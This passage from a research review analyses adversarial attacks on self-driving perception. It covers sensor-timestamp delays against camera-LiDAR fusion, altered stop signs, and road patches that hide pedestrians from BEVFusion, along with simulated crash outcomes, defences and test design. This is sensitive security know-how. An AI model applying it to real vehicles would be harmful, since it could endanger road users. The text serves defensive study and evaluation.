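In the last row, both streams are one frame late, so the network receives a consistent scene from a moment ago and should detect the cars as well as usual. The score collapses because the test compares those detections with the cars' current positions. The score was higher when only the LiDAR was delayed, which suggests that the current images helped correct some of the positions.

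So a low score here doesn't necessarily mean that the network failed to detect the car. A car with a relative speed of 10 m/s moves 1 m in the 0.1 seconds between KITTI's LiDAR sweeps. As in the removal tests, an error of that size can count as a miss even though a planner would still brake for the car. In the mirror tests, ordinary LiDAR points took 0.13 seconds to reach Autoware, longer than this one-frame delay.

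Longer delays are more serious, and they affect tracking differently. In a network that detects and tracks cars together, delaying the camera by three frames reduced tracking accuracy by 73%. Delaying both the camera and LiDAR streams by five frames reduced it by only 1.4%, but random delays of up to five frames in both streams reduced it by 60.5% because they scrambled the order of events.

Shahriar and colleagues went beyond recorded data and ran Autoware in a simulator. They replayed old LiDAR data with new timestamps, and the virtual car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on at an intersection. In another scene, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. Both are single demonstrations, and the study gives no collision rate. The simulated car had three LiDARs, and its only camera was for traffic lights, so no camera could have corrected the list of obstacles.

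As a defence, the researchers trained a detector to flag when image and LiDAR features stop matching over three consecutive pairs. With constant delays, it rated an attacked sample as more suspicious than a normal one 97% of the time on KITTI and 99% on nuScenes. With random delays, these rates fell to 92% and 88% because some pairs still matched by chance. The researchers also suggested cryptographically signing timestamps to make them harder to forge.

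### Why a high success rate may not change the driving

A study of altered stop signs shows that a detector's average detection rate can be misleading. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed signs from three earlier attacks on camera detectors and filmed them from 45 m to 4 m away. They measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance, then used those rates in the LGSVL simulator with a tracker, Apollo's lane-following planner and standard controllers.

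The attacks had average success rates of up to 71.2%. In ten closed-loop runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, none of them made the car run a stop sign.

The detection rates for the most successful attack, against the detector YOLO v2, explain most of this result:

| Distance | Normal sign detected | Altered sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
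| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The 71.2% is the average miss rate over nine distance ranges, and the last row combines four of them. The same average for the normal sign was 66.4%, because the detector never found one beyond 20 m. The alteration added only about 5 percentage points, mostly at distances where the car should already have been braking.

At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 m to brake and goes from 20 m to 15 m away in 0.37 seconds. A camera that records 30 frames a second would take about 11 frames in that time. A detection rate of 34.6% gives nearly four detections, which can be enough for a tracker to register the sign. In the simulation, the tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

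Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. Earlier methods had optimised the signs for a range of apparent sizes that did not match what a camera records on a real approach, and had ignored how the car brakes and how its stack tracks objects. Correcting both problems raised the violation rate by around 70%, presumably in percentage points, since the original attacks caused no violations. The earlier failures therefore do not prove that the stack was safe. An attack that fools a detector can also change how the car drives if its designer focuses on the distances that determine whether the car stops.

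### What a planner test of the road patch would need

Cheng and colleagues did not test their patches in a driving stack, partly because open-source stacks such as Apollo and Autoware.AI used object-level fusion. This is less of an obstacle now. Shahriar and colleagues say that industry-grade stacks, including Autoware, use BEVFusion.

Such a test could change the findings on the road patch, for example. In a separate experiment on Peking University's BEVFusion, a larger patch, 3 by 5 m, reduced mean average precision by 59% to 71% when it lay 7 to 9 m ahead. The reduction was only 9% at 9.5 m and 0.3% at 10 m.

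Suppose a car approaches at 30 km/h and a pedestrian stands close to the patch. The network detects the pedestrian normally until the car is about 9 m from the patch. The car needs about 8 m to stop, so a cautious planner would already be braking. At 30 km/h, the car travels from 9 m to 7 m in 0.24 seconds. Apollo's recent tracker keeps an undetected object for 0.3 seconds, so it could retain the pedestrian across the whole range that the researchers tested. If the patch also works from closer than 7 m, the tracker might drop the pedestrian while the car is still moving, and the planner might release the brakes.

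A car already waiting at the patch is in more danger, and Cheng and colleagues optimised their main patch for that situation. The car may never start tracking a pedestrian who steps in front of it. When the light turns green, a car that accelerates at 1.5 m/s² reaches about 16 km/h within 7 m. But as it moves forward, the patch shifts in the camera image and eventually leaves it. The car may then detect the pedestrian in time to stop, but a recording made from a stationary car cannot show whether it would.

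A closed-loop test would need to run the fusion network in a complete stack, with several junctions, waiting and approaching cars, and pedestrians who were absent from the data used to optimise the patch. It would also need runs with an ordinary painted pattern of the same size, because any large, colourful shape on the road might disturb the network slightly. Researchers could use logs from the detector, tracker and planner to find where the stack lost the pedestrian, and use the collision rate and impact speed to measure the consequences.

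The most useful comparison would be a run with the same patch and a LiDAR-only version of the network. The patch is flat and adds almost nothing to the point cloud, so the LiDAR-only car should stop. If it does, and the car with both sensors drives on and crashes, then adding the camera caused the crash.
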